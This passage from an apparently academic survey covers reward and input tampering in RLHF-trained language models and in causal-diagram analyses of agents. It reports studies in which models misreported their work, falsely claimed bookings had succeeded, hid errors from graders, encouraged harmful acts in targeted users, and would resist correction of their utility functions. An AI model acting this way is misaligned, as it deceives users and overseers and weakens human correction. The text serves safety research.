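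Many later papers cited *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* as evidence that standard RLHF teaches models to mislead people. A replication attempt, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), found that the question-answering set-up was far from standard. The reward model never saw the passage, and the policy saw so little of it that GPT-4o judged 86 to 88 percent of the questions impossible to answer. In the rerun, the trained policy chose the same letter about 98 percent of the time. The policy usually lacked the text it needed to answer correctly, and the reward model could not tell whether its answers were correct, so the most the policy could learn was to make them sound correct.

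The replicators then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and made some smaller changes. Accuracy now rose with reward during training, from 49 to 72 percent, instead of falling. Wen and colleagues replied, in a section of *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model. They argued that people with little time cannot check a long article either, and that many developers without a leading lab's computing budget also truncate their inputs.

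The replication seriously weakens the claim about standard RLHF, but it does not show what caused the original result. In one test, the replicators kept the new model but again withheld the passage from the reward model and cut it short for the policy. Accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as reward rose. They reran only the question-answering task with the general reward model and recruited no human evaluators. The programming result therefore stands for now, though the training software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

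The experiments fit Lang and colleagues' analysis better than they fit the original headline. A policy gains most from sounding right when it has no good way to find the answer and the grader cannot check it. When the policy and the grader both had the passage, answering correctly became the easier way to get a high reward.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found, in a different set-up, that approval and misleading language rose together after RLHF. The share of answers with a perfect rating rose by 48 percent, to more than 80 percent. On the paper's Marketplace benchmark, empty rhetoric, vague qualifications, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements) all became more common. The study did not isolate the effect of what the evaluators could see.

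### AI judges

AI judges can lack either the evidence or the ability to grade correctly. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured the effect of missing evidence by inserting faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. When a fault left the final reply unchanged, a judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34 to 76 percent of the faulty runs, depending on the type of fault. It flagged the corresponding correct runs equally often, because its input was identical. When the judge saw every step but was asked only about the reply, its flag rate was 69 percentage points higher on the faulty runs than on the correct ones. When it was also told to check each step, the difference was 100 points.

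A judge can have the evidence and still give it too little weight. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges of agents that operate a computer through its screen. The judges' main failure was accepting incomplete tasks as successes, because they relied more on the agent's written account than on the screen.

Models' accounts of their own work are often wrong. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files and report what they had covered. In 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs, the agent did not open every file, even by a lenient standard that counted a file as opened if the agent had seen one line unique to it. In 80.4 percent of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times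 as often as agents that had opened every file. The prompts did not pressure the models to lie. Smyth and colleagues did not test whether training caused the false reports, but a grader that read only those reports would have had no way to penalise them.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used RLAIF, which is RLHF with an AI judge in place of human feedback, to train a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems. The judge was a weaker model, Flash Lite, which was kept fixed. It read the whole written solution but not Flash's private reasoning. During training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts became less closely related to the right answers. This confirms the basic concern of Wen and colleagues with a much stronger model and without the missing passages, although the judge was an AI rather than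 a person.

Adding a critic that argued against each solution kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without the critic and 77.3 percent when a program checked the answers. The critic needed a strict word limit because the judge favoured long arguments, and without a limit the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. The critic was given only the question and the written solution. It could help the judge notice a bad step in a proof, but a critic with the same limited input could not point out an error message that had never reached the log.

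### Detecting tampered measurements

Developers can add more measurements, but a model that affects one may affect them all. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets for testing whether a detector can tell real successes from faked ones when every measurement indicates success. In the simplest dataset, a short program may remove a diamond from a vault. Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description contains the word "Diamond". A program can take the diamond, leave an equally hard rock behind and rewrite the functions that report the shine and the description.

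The detector starts from a language model that can predict the measurements. It has a trusted set of simple examples whose measurements are all correct, and a larger set in which some are faked, with no labels to show which. One method looks for signs inside the model that distinguish cases where the measurements disagree with each other, since partial disagreement suggests failed tampering. The researchers scored each method by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake one.

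Several methods beat simple baselines on the diamond dataset, though the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a detector trained on the true labels. On stories about an AI that must reach a profit target, the best method fell well short of such a detector. On the most realistic dataset, which contains programs that pass their tests but may be wrong, no method came much closer to such a detector than the simple baselines did.

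The researchers wrote or generated all the tampering themselves, so these results do not show how well the methods work on tampering that a model learns in training. Wen and colleagues found that a similar kind of detector did little better than chance on the errors of their RLHF-trained model, although it had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it.

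### How far the delusion-box argument applies

Ring and Orseau's agent shows itself whatever scores highest. A language model's score depends on what its *grader* observes, which the model can partly affect. If a false appearance scores higher than anything honest work can achieve, maximising the score favours the false appearance. This central part of Ring and Orseau's argument also applies to language models, and the theorem about apparent returns is a version of it for graders.

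It also applies to models that do not plan to mislead anyone. Suppose a model initially hides installation errors in 1 percent of its attempts and shows them in the rest. In the first case in the table, the trusting evaluator's scores favour hiding by 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 points. With the drift penalty from RLHF, the best policy multiplies the original odds of hiding by exp(1.5/β). This raises hiding from 1 percent to about 17 percent of attempts at β = 0.5, and to more than 99.9 percent at β = 0.1. The model does not need to know that an evaluator exists. However, the reward cannot strengthen hiding if the model never hides an error during training, whereas Ring and Orseau's agent could work out the benefits of the box in advance.

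The analogy is weaker in two other respects. First, the box gives the agent complete control of its input, while a model can usually change only part of what the grader sees. If the grader reruns the tests on a separate machine, a false report does not change their result. Second, graders interpret what they see. An agent that maximises a reward in its input gets the full benefit of a maximum reading even if it knows the reading is fake. A grader that learns that missing error messages often mean hidden failures can mark down logs without them, so that hiding errors no longer raises the reward. But as the installation example shows, the grader may then also mark down honest runs that produce the same log.

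A misleading output is input tampering if it corrupts the grader's information, and reward gaming if the grader has the right information but makes a mistake. Redirecting error messages away from a log that developers rely on to record failures is input tampering. A wrong proof that a weak judge accepts is reward gaming, because the judge had the whole proof.

The robot hand is a borderline case because it blocked the camera's view of the object, but it is better classed as reward gaming than as input tampering. The camera showed the scene as it was designed to, and moving the hand in front of it was an ordinary part of the task. The flaw was that a flat image could not show depth. The robot would have been tampering with the input if it had turned the camera or held a picture in front of it.

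A false final report is harder to classify, because the report is both the output being scored and evidence about what the agent did. Its category depends on what else the developers gave the grader to read. If the grader has the full record of the run and still accepts the report, it has misjudged good evidence, and the model has gamed the reward. If the report is the grader's only source of information about the run, a false claim in it corrupts that information, which makes it input tampering.

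## Reward tampering analysed with causal diagrams

A false report corrupts a grader's input but leaves its program unchanged. An agent might instead change that program, its parameters, or the updates that people send to it. A partial precedent is a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent trained on the game's score could in principle use this bug to write the score directly.

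Developers can isolate or encrypt the process that computes the reward, but Everitt and colleagues expect a sufficiently capable agent to get around most such defences. In their work on reward tampering, first released in 2019 and revised in 2021, they mainly use causal influence diagrams to look for designs that give the agent no reason to tamper.

### How to read a causal influence diagram

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem. Square nodes stand for the agent's decisions, circles for chance events, and diamonds for utilities. The agent maximises the expected sum of the utilities. A solid arrow from one event to another means the first may directly affect the second. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. The arrows never form a loop, so a situation that develops over time needs a separate set of nodes for each step.

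Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use the example of a program that chooses posts for a user and earns a reward for each click. The choice of posts is the decision, the user's opinions after reading them are a chance event, and the clicks are the utility. Posts affect clicks directly, because some are more interesting than others, but they also affect clicks by changing what the user thinks:

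posts → opinions → clicks

An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can do so and the event raises its reward. Influencing X can therefore be an instrumental goal only if X lies on a directed path from one of the agent's decisions to a utility, as the user's opinions do.

Suppose the program shows an angry post, which makes the user more partisan, and the user clicks on it with probability 0.5. If the user saw the same post but had the opinions that a neutral post would have left, the probability would be 0.3. The difference of 0.2 is what the program gains by changing the user's opinions, apart from what it gains by showing a post that attracts clicks anyway.

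The designers can remove the path by training a separate model of the user's original preferences and rewarding the program for the clicks that this model predicts. The user's later opinions then have no effect on the reward. But the model has to predict what the *original* user would click on. If its training data came from people who had just read a series of angry posts, its predictions would reflect opinions that the posts had already changed. Even with a good model, the posts may make the user angrier, but as a side effect and not as a way to earn reward.

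A missing path rules out an instrumental goal, but a path does not prove that there is one, because an arrow means only that one event *may* affect another, and in a particular case the effect may be zero. *Agent Incentives* proves that, in a diagram with one decision, an instrumental goal to influence X is possible exactly when a path runs from the decision through X to a utility. "Possible" means that some set of numbers consistent with the diagram would produce the goal. The diagram also cannot show which of two incentives is stronger, and a designer who leaves out an arrow may wrongly rule out a goal that the agent has.

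Some events affect the reward only through the agent's later decisions. A robot gets no reward for a clean camera lens itself, but it may wipe the lens because a clearer picture helps it choose where to go. When every path from an event to the reward passes through the agent's actions, the agent's only possible reason to influence the event is to make it more informative about something else.

### Rocks, diamonds and a reward that can change

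Everitt and colleagues apply these rules to a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The reward at time t is

Rₜ = θ_diamond,ₜ × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock,ₜ × (rocks in the goal area).

The two parameters, written θ, are each −1 or +1, and each has its own square on the grid. Whenever the agent steps on one of these squares, the matching parameter switches sign. Another square holds the user, who sets the diamond parameter to +1 and the rock parameter to −1 when the agent visits. The user wants diamonds, but the program initially rewards rocks and penalises diamonds.

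The designers rely on the conditions that the agent does not walk around the user and does not step on the parameter squares. Everitt and colleagues define tampering with the reward function as influencing it by breaking conditions of this kind. An agent that avoids the user to keep the wrong parameters is therefore tampering, even though it has not altered anything. The definition depends on the designers' intentions, because without them the parameter squares are just squares that affect later rewards.

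The grid contains one diamond and two rocks. If the goal area has room for all three, the designs compare as follows once the agent has finished moving objects.

| Design | What it does about the parameters | Contents of the goal area | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | Sets both to +1 | Diamond and both rocks | −1 |
| Current reward function, plans for later changes | Avoids the user | Both rocks | −2 |
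| Current reward function, ignores later changes | Passes the user on its way | Diamond | 1 |
| Direct learning | Visits the user to learn the task | Diamond | 1 |
| Counterfactual reward function | Predicts what the user would have set | Diamond | 1 |

The standard agent maximises the rewards it will receive, each computed with the parameters in force at the time. It switches the diamond parameter to +1, stays away from the user and collects everything, which earns it 3 points per step. It could have earned at most 2 with the original parameters and at most 1 with the user's parameters.

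In the diagram, the agent's first action, A₁, can raise the next reward, R₂, through the positions of the objects, S₂, or through the parameters, Θ₂:

A₁ → S₂ → R₂

A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂

The user benefits from the positions, not the parameters, so the designers want the agent to earn its reward only through S₂. The path through Θ₂ means that tampering may be an instrumental goal, and with the numbers in this grid, it is one. The agent would gain nothing by tampering if the starting function already gave every state the maximum reward, or if the episode ended before the agent could switch the parameter and move the diamond, although the path would still exist in both cases.

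Rewards based on the agent's whole history, one of the remedies for input tampering, do not solve this problem. Once the agent has installed a new reward function, the old one can no longer penalise it for doing so.

### Judging the future with the current reward function

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a hypothetical program that can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It can replace its utility function, but only if the new function is provably better according to the old one. Everitt and colleagues think Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem of tampering with the reward function, and they call his solution *current-reward-function optimisation*.

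In reinforcement learning, the solution changes the sum the agent maximises. When a standard agent plans at time k, it adds up R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over the future steps t, scoring each future state with the parameters in force at that step. An agent that uses its current reward function adds up R(Sₜ; Θₖ) instead. With the starting parameters, it values the two rocks at 2 points per step, the diamond at −1, and all three objects at 1. Switching the diamond parameter would not change these values, so the agent gains nothing by it.

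This protects the function but not the information it receives. Schmidhuber's typical utility function is the expected sum of the rewards that reach the machine as inputs, so a Gödel machine might still prove that it should take control of the source of those rewards. Schmidhuber mentions environments in which the best strategy is to activate a pleasure centre repeatedly, as fast as possible. In such an environment, the machine might delete most of its own software, including its proof searcher.

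An agent that uses its current reward function can also undo its own work. If the user corrects that function's parameters halfway through, the agent will push rocks into the goal area and later push them out again. This is called time-inconsistency, and designers have to decide whether the agent should take it into account when it plans.

**Planning for later changes.** Everitt and colleagues call an agent that does so *TI-considering*. This agent predicts that if it meets the user, its later self will collect the diamond, which its current function values at −1 per step. If it avoids the user, its later self will keep the rocks in place, for 2 points per step. It therefore accepts a detour to avoid the user. The path in the diagram passes through the agent's own next action:

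A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃

*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that resists being made to value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. The page also lists exceptions. A very poor system might accept payment to adopt a marketer's goals, and a defeated military system might accept new goals that keep some of its old ones rather than be destroyed. Both systems would accept the change because the alternative is worse by their current goals.

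*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turns Omohundro's argument into theorems and shows that it does not apply to every agent design. The paper gives the example of a chess agent that enters its moves as text. Because of a bug, the agent can also enter a command that makes its utility function return 1 whatever happens. An agent that scores each future with the utility function it will have in that future enters the command. An agent that uses its current utility function and predicts its own later behaviour does not, because it predicts that it would then have no reason to win.

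The 2016 paper proves that every optimal policy for this second agent makes only harmless modifications to itself. Hibbard had proved a weaker result, because his agent modified itself only when it strictly gained by doing so, and so left itself unchanged whenever the options were tied. The stronger result also means that the agent will resist the designers' attempts to correct a mistake in its utility function. And if they intend the function to change as the agent learns, the agent will prefer to become one that no longer learns.

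A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if it would keep its current reward function and choose all its later actions accordingly. It expects 2 points per step from the rocks whether or not it meets the user, so it does not make a detour to avoid the user. On its way to the rocks it passes the user, who corrects the parameters, and from then on it collects the diamond. The idea comes from Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's 2016 work on safely interruptible agents.

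The good outcome depends partly on the layout of the grid. This agent has no reason to avoid the user or to look for them. If its shortest route to the rocks crossed a parameter square, it would step on that square. The 2016 paper treats the same indifference as a danger, because an agent that ignores the effects of modifying itself may damage its own program by accident. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

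Everitt and colleagues suggest that, among ordinary learning algorithms, some versions of SARSA may naturally be TI-considering and Q-learning may naturally be TI-ignoring. SARSA estimates the value of an action using the action the agent actually takes next, so its estimates can include the effects of a later change in behaviour. Q-learning uses the best next action according to its current estimates, even if the agent will do something else.

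### Three assumptions about the reward function

The results for both kinds of agent assume that the diagram lacks certain arrows, and each of these arrows represents a realistic way for the designs to fail.

The reward function has to be *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. Suppose a company's purchasing agent negotiates with a supplier who can read its reward function and who offers better terms to agents that value keeping their promises. The agent may then have a reason to rewrite its function to look more trustworthy, even if it judges the result by its old function.

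The reward function must also be *uninformative* about how the world will develop. Suppose the user quickly corrects a wrong parameter when at work but leaves it alone when away. A TI-considering agent could then change a parameter to find out whether the user is at work, by seeing whether it changes back. TI-ignoring agents do not need this assumption, because they plan as if their later selves would not see the later parameters.

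Finally, the reward function has to be *state-based*, meaning that the reward depends on the rocks and diamonds and not on the parameters. Designers might deliberately break this assumption by subtracting points whenever a parameter changes. In the grid, a large enough penalty would discourage the agent from stepping on the parameter squares, but it would also give a TI-ignoring agent a reason to avoid the user, whose correction changes both parameters. The agent would then collect rocks. According to the 2016 paper, penalties for self-modification could also prevent useful changes, such as switching to faster code that behaves the same way.

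If the assumptions hold, the only instrumental goal a TI-considering agent can have for the reward function is to preserve it, and a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence it at all. Everitt and colleagues accept that many real settings will not fully satisfy the assumptions, and recommend judging case by case how much the violations matter.

### Learning a reward function without influencing it

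A TI-ignoring agent accepts corrections but never prepares for them, so it may use up something that its next reward function will reward. The two remaining designs avoid this by treating the current function as provisional. Both aim to make the learning process *uninfluenceable*, meaning that the agent cannot steer what it expects to learn about its task.

A **direct learning** agent tries to maximise the intended reward function, which it cannot observe, and treats what the user does as evidence about it. Suppose the agent thinks the user is equally likely to want diamonds or rocks, with each wanted object worth 1 point and each unwanted one −1. Collecting the two rocks is then worth 2 or −2 points per step, and collecting the diamond is worth 1 or −1, so both options average 0. If the agent visits the user first to learn which they want, it can collect the right objects, for an average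 of (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5, so it visits the user as soon as it can.

Like Dewey's value learners, the agent has to score each possible future using what it would have learned in that future. Everitt and colleagues warn that programmers may be tempted to score every plan with the agent's present estimate instead, which would give the agent no reason to visit the user.

The agent cannot change the intended reward function, because it is a fact about what the user wants. The agent can change the evidence, but the evidence affects its reward only through the agent's later choices. Under assumptions like the three above, its only reason to influence the evidence is to make it more informative. Designers usually want this, though an agent might also do it by interrogating the user against their will.

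The main difficulty, as for value learners, is specifying how the evidence relates to the intended reward function. The agent cannot learn this from experience, because it never observes the intended rewards. One proposal is to assume that users act more or less rationally to get what they want. But if the agent has interfered with a user's message, the message need not reflect what a rational user would say. An agent that treats such a message as genuine will learn the wrong task. It may also mistake a genuine correction for a corrupted one and ignore it.

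An agent with a **counterfactual reward function** scores what actually happens using the reward function the user would have given it if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. In the grid, the safe policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. If the agent has learned how the user sets the parameters, it can predict that the safe policy would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it collects the diamond. Avoiding the user or stepping on a parameter square would not help it, because neither changes what would have happened under the safe policy.

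The agent can learn how the user updates the reward function by observing the updates, so the designers do not have to specify what each one implies about the user's wishes. But the user may make a correction that would have been unnecessary under the safe policy. Suppose the agent blocks a doorway with rocks and the user responds by adding a penalty for blocked doorways. An agent that had stood next to the user would not have prompted this penalty, so the counterfactual reward function may not include it, and the agent may ignore it.

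Both designs can require a lot of computation. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining them with the TI-ignoring approach by making the agent ignore possible changes to its learning process. The agent would still prepare for new reward functions but would have no reason to stop the user from replacing the learning process. If the learning went wrong, the user could switch to a process that always returns the current reward function.

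### The easy and hard problems of wireheading

Abram Demski distinguishes an easy problem of wireheading, which these designs solve, from a hard one, which they leave open. The easy problem is to stop an agent from tampering with a function that already expresses what its designers want. Dewey's observation-utility maximisers solve it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, consider building the reward process into the agent as a box that punishes attempts to modify it. An agent that aims for a high output from the box still has a reason to defeat this defence. It loses that reason if it scores its plans with the box as it is now, which is current-reward-function optimisation.

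The hard problem arises when nobody can write down the reward function and the agent has to learn it from people, because the agent may then have a reason to change the people. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people want nothing except more of the drug. Suppose the agent's goal is to satisfy whatever people will want later, and it can satisfy either 60 percent of their present wishes or all of their wishes once they have taken the drug. It will give them the drug, and it doesn't have to change any part of its own program to do so.

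The designers could make the agent score plans by what it currently thinks people want. It would then reject the drug. But if it plans for later changes in its view of what people want, it may also try to stop people from changing their minds or correcting its mistakes. If it ignores those changes, it accepts corrections but has no particular reason to leave people's wishes alone, and might alter them as a side effect.

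Direct learning lets the agent keep learning while treating what people say on the drug as poor evidence of what they really want. For this to work, the designers have to specify which influences corrupt the evidence. That is easy for the drug but much harder for a persuasive argument, which can change someone's mind by informing or misleading them. A counterfactual reward function removes the need to specify these influences only if the designers can find a safe policy that has little influence on people. The causal diagrams show where the agent's influence has to stop, but designers still need a theory of how people form and express their wishes.

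### Online learning and separate training phases

Everitt and colleagues study the agent's incentives to tamper and leave aside harm it causes as a side effect. They assume a single intended task, discrete time steps, and clear boundaries between the agent's actions, its observations and the rest of the world. Their designs do not correct a misspecified reward function. They provide pseudo-code for each design and say the next step is to develop practical, scalable algorithms and run experimental tests.

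The model also describes online reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns about its environment and rewards while deployed. The agent acts in the same world that contains the process computing its reward, so its actions may affect that process. Developers often collect data first and then train on it instead. Everitt and colleagues expect many of their results to apply in some form to such training, but leave the details to later work.

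## The causal analysis applied to training from human feedback

RLHF has separate phases for writing outputs, rating them and training, and developers decide how each phase feeds into the next. Its causal influence diagram therefore depends on details such as when the developers refit the reward model and who rates the outputs. In the diagrams below, each output is a decision and each score is a utility, so instrumental goals can lie only on paths from an output to a score.

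A language model receives no reward while in use. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, call the utility of a system that has finished learning "a kind of fiction". They keep it in their diagrams because they expect the system to act as if it were still maximising its training reward. Turner's argument gives some reason to doubt that, so it is safer to read a path to a score as something training can reinforce than as something the model wants.

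### Five training set-ups

| Set-up | Every path from output to score | Origin of the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, frozen reward model | answer → score | Published for supervised learning, adapted here |
| Repeated rounds, reward model refitted on ratings of the policy's outputs | answer → score; answer → ratings → refitted reward model → later scores | Published for reward modelling, divided into rounds here |
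| Long conversation scored by the user | reply → rating; reply → user's beliefs, wishes or actions → rating; reply → user's next message → next reply → rating | Published for a program that chooses posts, extended to several turns here |
| Agent scored on the state in which it leaves a computer | commands → finished work → score; commands → logs and reports → score; commands → tests or grading code → score | Published for changeable reward functions and corrupted inputs, combined here |
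| Model that grades itself | answer → score; grade → score; answer or grade → parameter update → later answers and grades → later scores | New here |

When the policy gives a single answer, the reward model's parameters affect the score, but no arrow leads from the answer to the parameters, because the developers fixed them beforehand. Reward-function tampering and feedback tampering are therefore impossible unless the training software has a bug that allows them. The policy can earn a high score only by doing good work, exploiting the reward model's errors, or misleading the model about something it cannot check.

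The score also has to be given before anyone acts on the answer. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that predicts share prices and is scored after people have traded on its predictions. If traders trust it, a forecast that a company will be worthless in a week may bankrupt the company and so receive the highest score. Scoring after the trades adds a causal path from the answer, through the world, to the score.

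For the agent on a computer, running clean copies of the tests on another machine removes the causal path through the tests, but the path through logs and reports remains.

If a frozen copy of a model grades the model's answers, the causal diagram is the same as for a single answer. If the same parameters write and grade the answers, each update changes the grader too. And if training also rewards the model for the grades it gives, the grade becomes a second decision with a direct arrow to the score, so the best policy is to give every answer full marks.

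### Refitting the reward model between rounds

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that the first reward model learns from the initial model's outputs, which mostly deserve low scores, so it becomes unreliable as the policy's outputs improve. Several projects have therefore collected new ratings, refitted the reward model and trained the policy again, at considerable expense. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated this cycle with a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human raters. Policies exploited the learned reward model less with each round, although the gains levelled off after three rounds. Because the policy could not influence the fixed gold-standard model, the simulation provides no evidence about feedback tampering.

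Suppose raters give scores between 0 and 1, and the current reward model gives a plain answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.6. Suppose also that raters who spend a round reading flattery become more generous, and that the refitted model then gives every answer 0.3 more. A policy that maximised its total over two rounds would flatter first, for 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6, because plain answers in both rounds would earn only 1.4. RLHF never computes that total. The first round compares 0.7 with 0.6 and trains the policy to give plain answers. (If raters only compared pairs of answers, extra generosity towards everything would cancel out, and the flattery would have to change their rankings.)

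Optimising a frozen reward model round by round thus resembles the design that Everitt and colleagues call TI-ignoring, in which an agent plans as if its current reward function would last. The first round gives the policy no reason to influence the raters, or to hide a bad habit from them so that the next reward model will keep rewarding it. The method also shares that design's weakness, since nothing prevents the policy from influencing the ratings by accident. If flattery had scored 0.8 in the first round for some other reason, raters would have read a lot of it, which might have changed their tastes and therefore the next reward model.

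The resemblance is only partial, because an RLHF policy does not have to plan. The argument also covers only what the score rewards. A model that already had its own goal might still try to influence its next reward model, and a diagram whose only utility is the score cannot show this.

### Users whose preferences change

In a long conversation, the rater may change before giving the rating. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) replaces the usual single reward function with a family of functions R_θ, where θ is the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ.

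In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially values being shown them at −100, but once they have influenced him he values it at +100. If doing nothing is worth 0, and each step counts at the value Bob gives it at the time, then showing him conspiracy theories for H steps is worth

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2).

This is positive for any conversation longer than two steps, so the AI converts Bob at the first opportunity. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained with reinforcement learning on clicks have roughly this objective.

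The AI could instead score every step with Bob's initial reward function, which is one way to interpret training against a frozen reward model. It would then leave him alone. But if Bob were a conspiracy theorist at the start, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories forever, because his initial preferences favour them. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Their example is a therapy chatbot with a reward model fitted to a client who endorses unhealthy thought patterns. The chatbot would keep encouraging these patterns even if the client would otherwise have come to question them.

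Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that all of them either reward influence people may not want or are so cautious that doing nothing is often the only optimal policy. The formal model cannot determine which influence is acceptable. If the example involved an exercise programme that Bob hated at first and later loved, instead of conspiracy theories, every number could stay the same, yet many people would approve of the AI's persistence. A causal diagram has the same limitation, since it can show that a path runs through the user but not whether that influence is objectionable.

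In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They repeated a cycle of new conversations, ratings and training. The model's behaviour was almost entirely acceptable at first, but it learned harmful behaviour within a few cycles.

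| Conversation | What the model learned | How this raised ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | To encourage drug use, theft or violence that the user already wanted to engage in | The user already rewarded encouragement |
| Politics | To agree strongly with any view, however extreme | The user already rewarded agreement |
| Booking a trip | To report failed bookings as successful, or to talk the user out of the trip | The user did not see the error, or no longer wanted the booking |
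| Advice on a risky activity | To leave out the harms | More users tried the activity, enjoyed it and gave better ratings |

The therapy and politics results are reward gaming because the model exploited existing preferences. A false booking report misleads the grader. Only the advice on risky activities and the attempts to talk users out of trips raised ratings by changing the user. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the advice set-up is unrealistic. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that training produces whatever behavior raters reward, but weaker evidence of feedback tampering.

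In another version of the therapy conversations, only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and treated everyone else properly. Because an answer's score depends on the user who receives it, a policy that targets these users loses no ratings, while encouraging everyone would lose ratings from the other 98 percent. The targeting persisted when the descriptions no longer called these users gullible.

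The countermeasures worked poorly. Training on up to 75 percent ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's results on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Using GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings. In the booking task, filtering stopped the false reports, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead.

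The conversations had only one or two exchanges, and no real users took part. Williams and colleagues also tried training over as many as ten steps, but it was unstable and produced no more harmful behaviour than the short version. The slow influence in the Bob example therefore remains largely untested.

Later work on sycophancy supports the simpler explanation that models exploit people's existing tastes. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a test of 11 models, which in 48 percent of cases affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took. Preference datasets also rewarded this kind of sycophancy. But earlier studies disagree about whether models are already sycophantic before RLHF, so a model's flattery is not in itself evidence that ratings caused it.

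### Selection across training runs

This analysis assumes that only the training objective shapes the policy. Developers also decide which runs to continue and which versions to release, and those decisions can depend on effects that don't influence any single update.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish an incentive that is present from one that is revealed. An incentive is present if some behaviour would improve performance, but it stays hidden if the learner would not pick up that behaviour however long it trained. To see what reveals a hidden incentive, they had learners play a version of the prisoner's dilemma against their own previous move.

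| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more at the current step, so a learner trained only on immediate reward should defect. But always defecting earns −0.5 per step, while always cooperating earns 0. Cooperation represents any action that lowers reward now but changes the environment so that later rewards are higher, such as making users easier to please.

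Learners trained with policy gradients alone almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best. It ranks learners by their latest reward. A learner that consistently cooperates scores 0 and one that consistently defects scores −0.5, so cooperators survive even though every update within a run pushes learners towards defection. Large populations often learned to cooperate.

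The flattery example works the same way. Suppose two training runs have separate groups of raters. The run that gives plain answers scores 0.7 in both rounds, and the run that happens to flatter scores 0.6 and then 1.0. Developers who keep the run with the highest final score will choose the flattering one, even though neither round rewarded flattery.

Other things besides selection can reveal such an incentive. Without selection, a Q-learner that gave no weight to later rewards still cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs. Because it seldom changed its move, it mostly compared the reward of 0 for repeated cooperation with the −0.5 for repeated defection. A diagram of the objective would be the same for the runs where the learner cooperated and the runs where it did not.

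Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping*, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that one learner's investment benefits another. This reduced cooperation to nearly its ordinary level in most versions of the game. It did not work in a simulated news service, where population-based training had increased both the accuracy of recommendations and the drift in users' interests.

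For language models, the danger depends on whether a run can change its own later scores. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* selects among runs, but its answer checkers and test suites are fixed, so their scoring does not become more generous. The risk is probably greatest when developers give different versions to separate groups of users for weeks and keep the version with the best ratings. If all versions share the same raters and those raters become more generous, every version benefits, much as in context swapping.

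Influence can also build up outside the model's parameters. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a misleading instruction saved in a shared prompt can affect a whole class of later answers. Developers can at least read a saved prompt and restore an earlier version.

Diagrams also leave out the formulas behind their arrows. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) describes an agent with a safety layer that makes it indifferent to changes in its reward function. The best diagram of this agent fits the version without the safety layer equally well, because the layer works by adding a term to the reward.

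### Decoupled approval

Developers need people's reactions, so they cannot simply remove every path through the people who give ratings. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, instead change which action a rating is about. Each step of their method works as follows:

1. The policy independently samples two actions, one to take and one to ask about.
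2. The agent takes the first action, which may corrupt the feedback.
3. A supervisor rates the second action, considering its long-term consequences.
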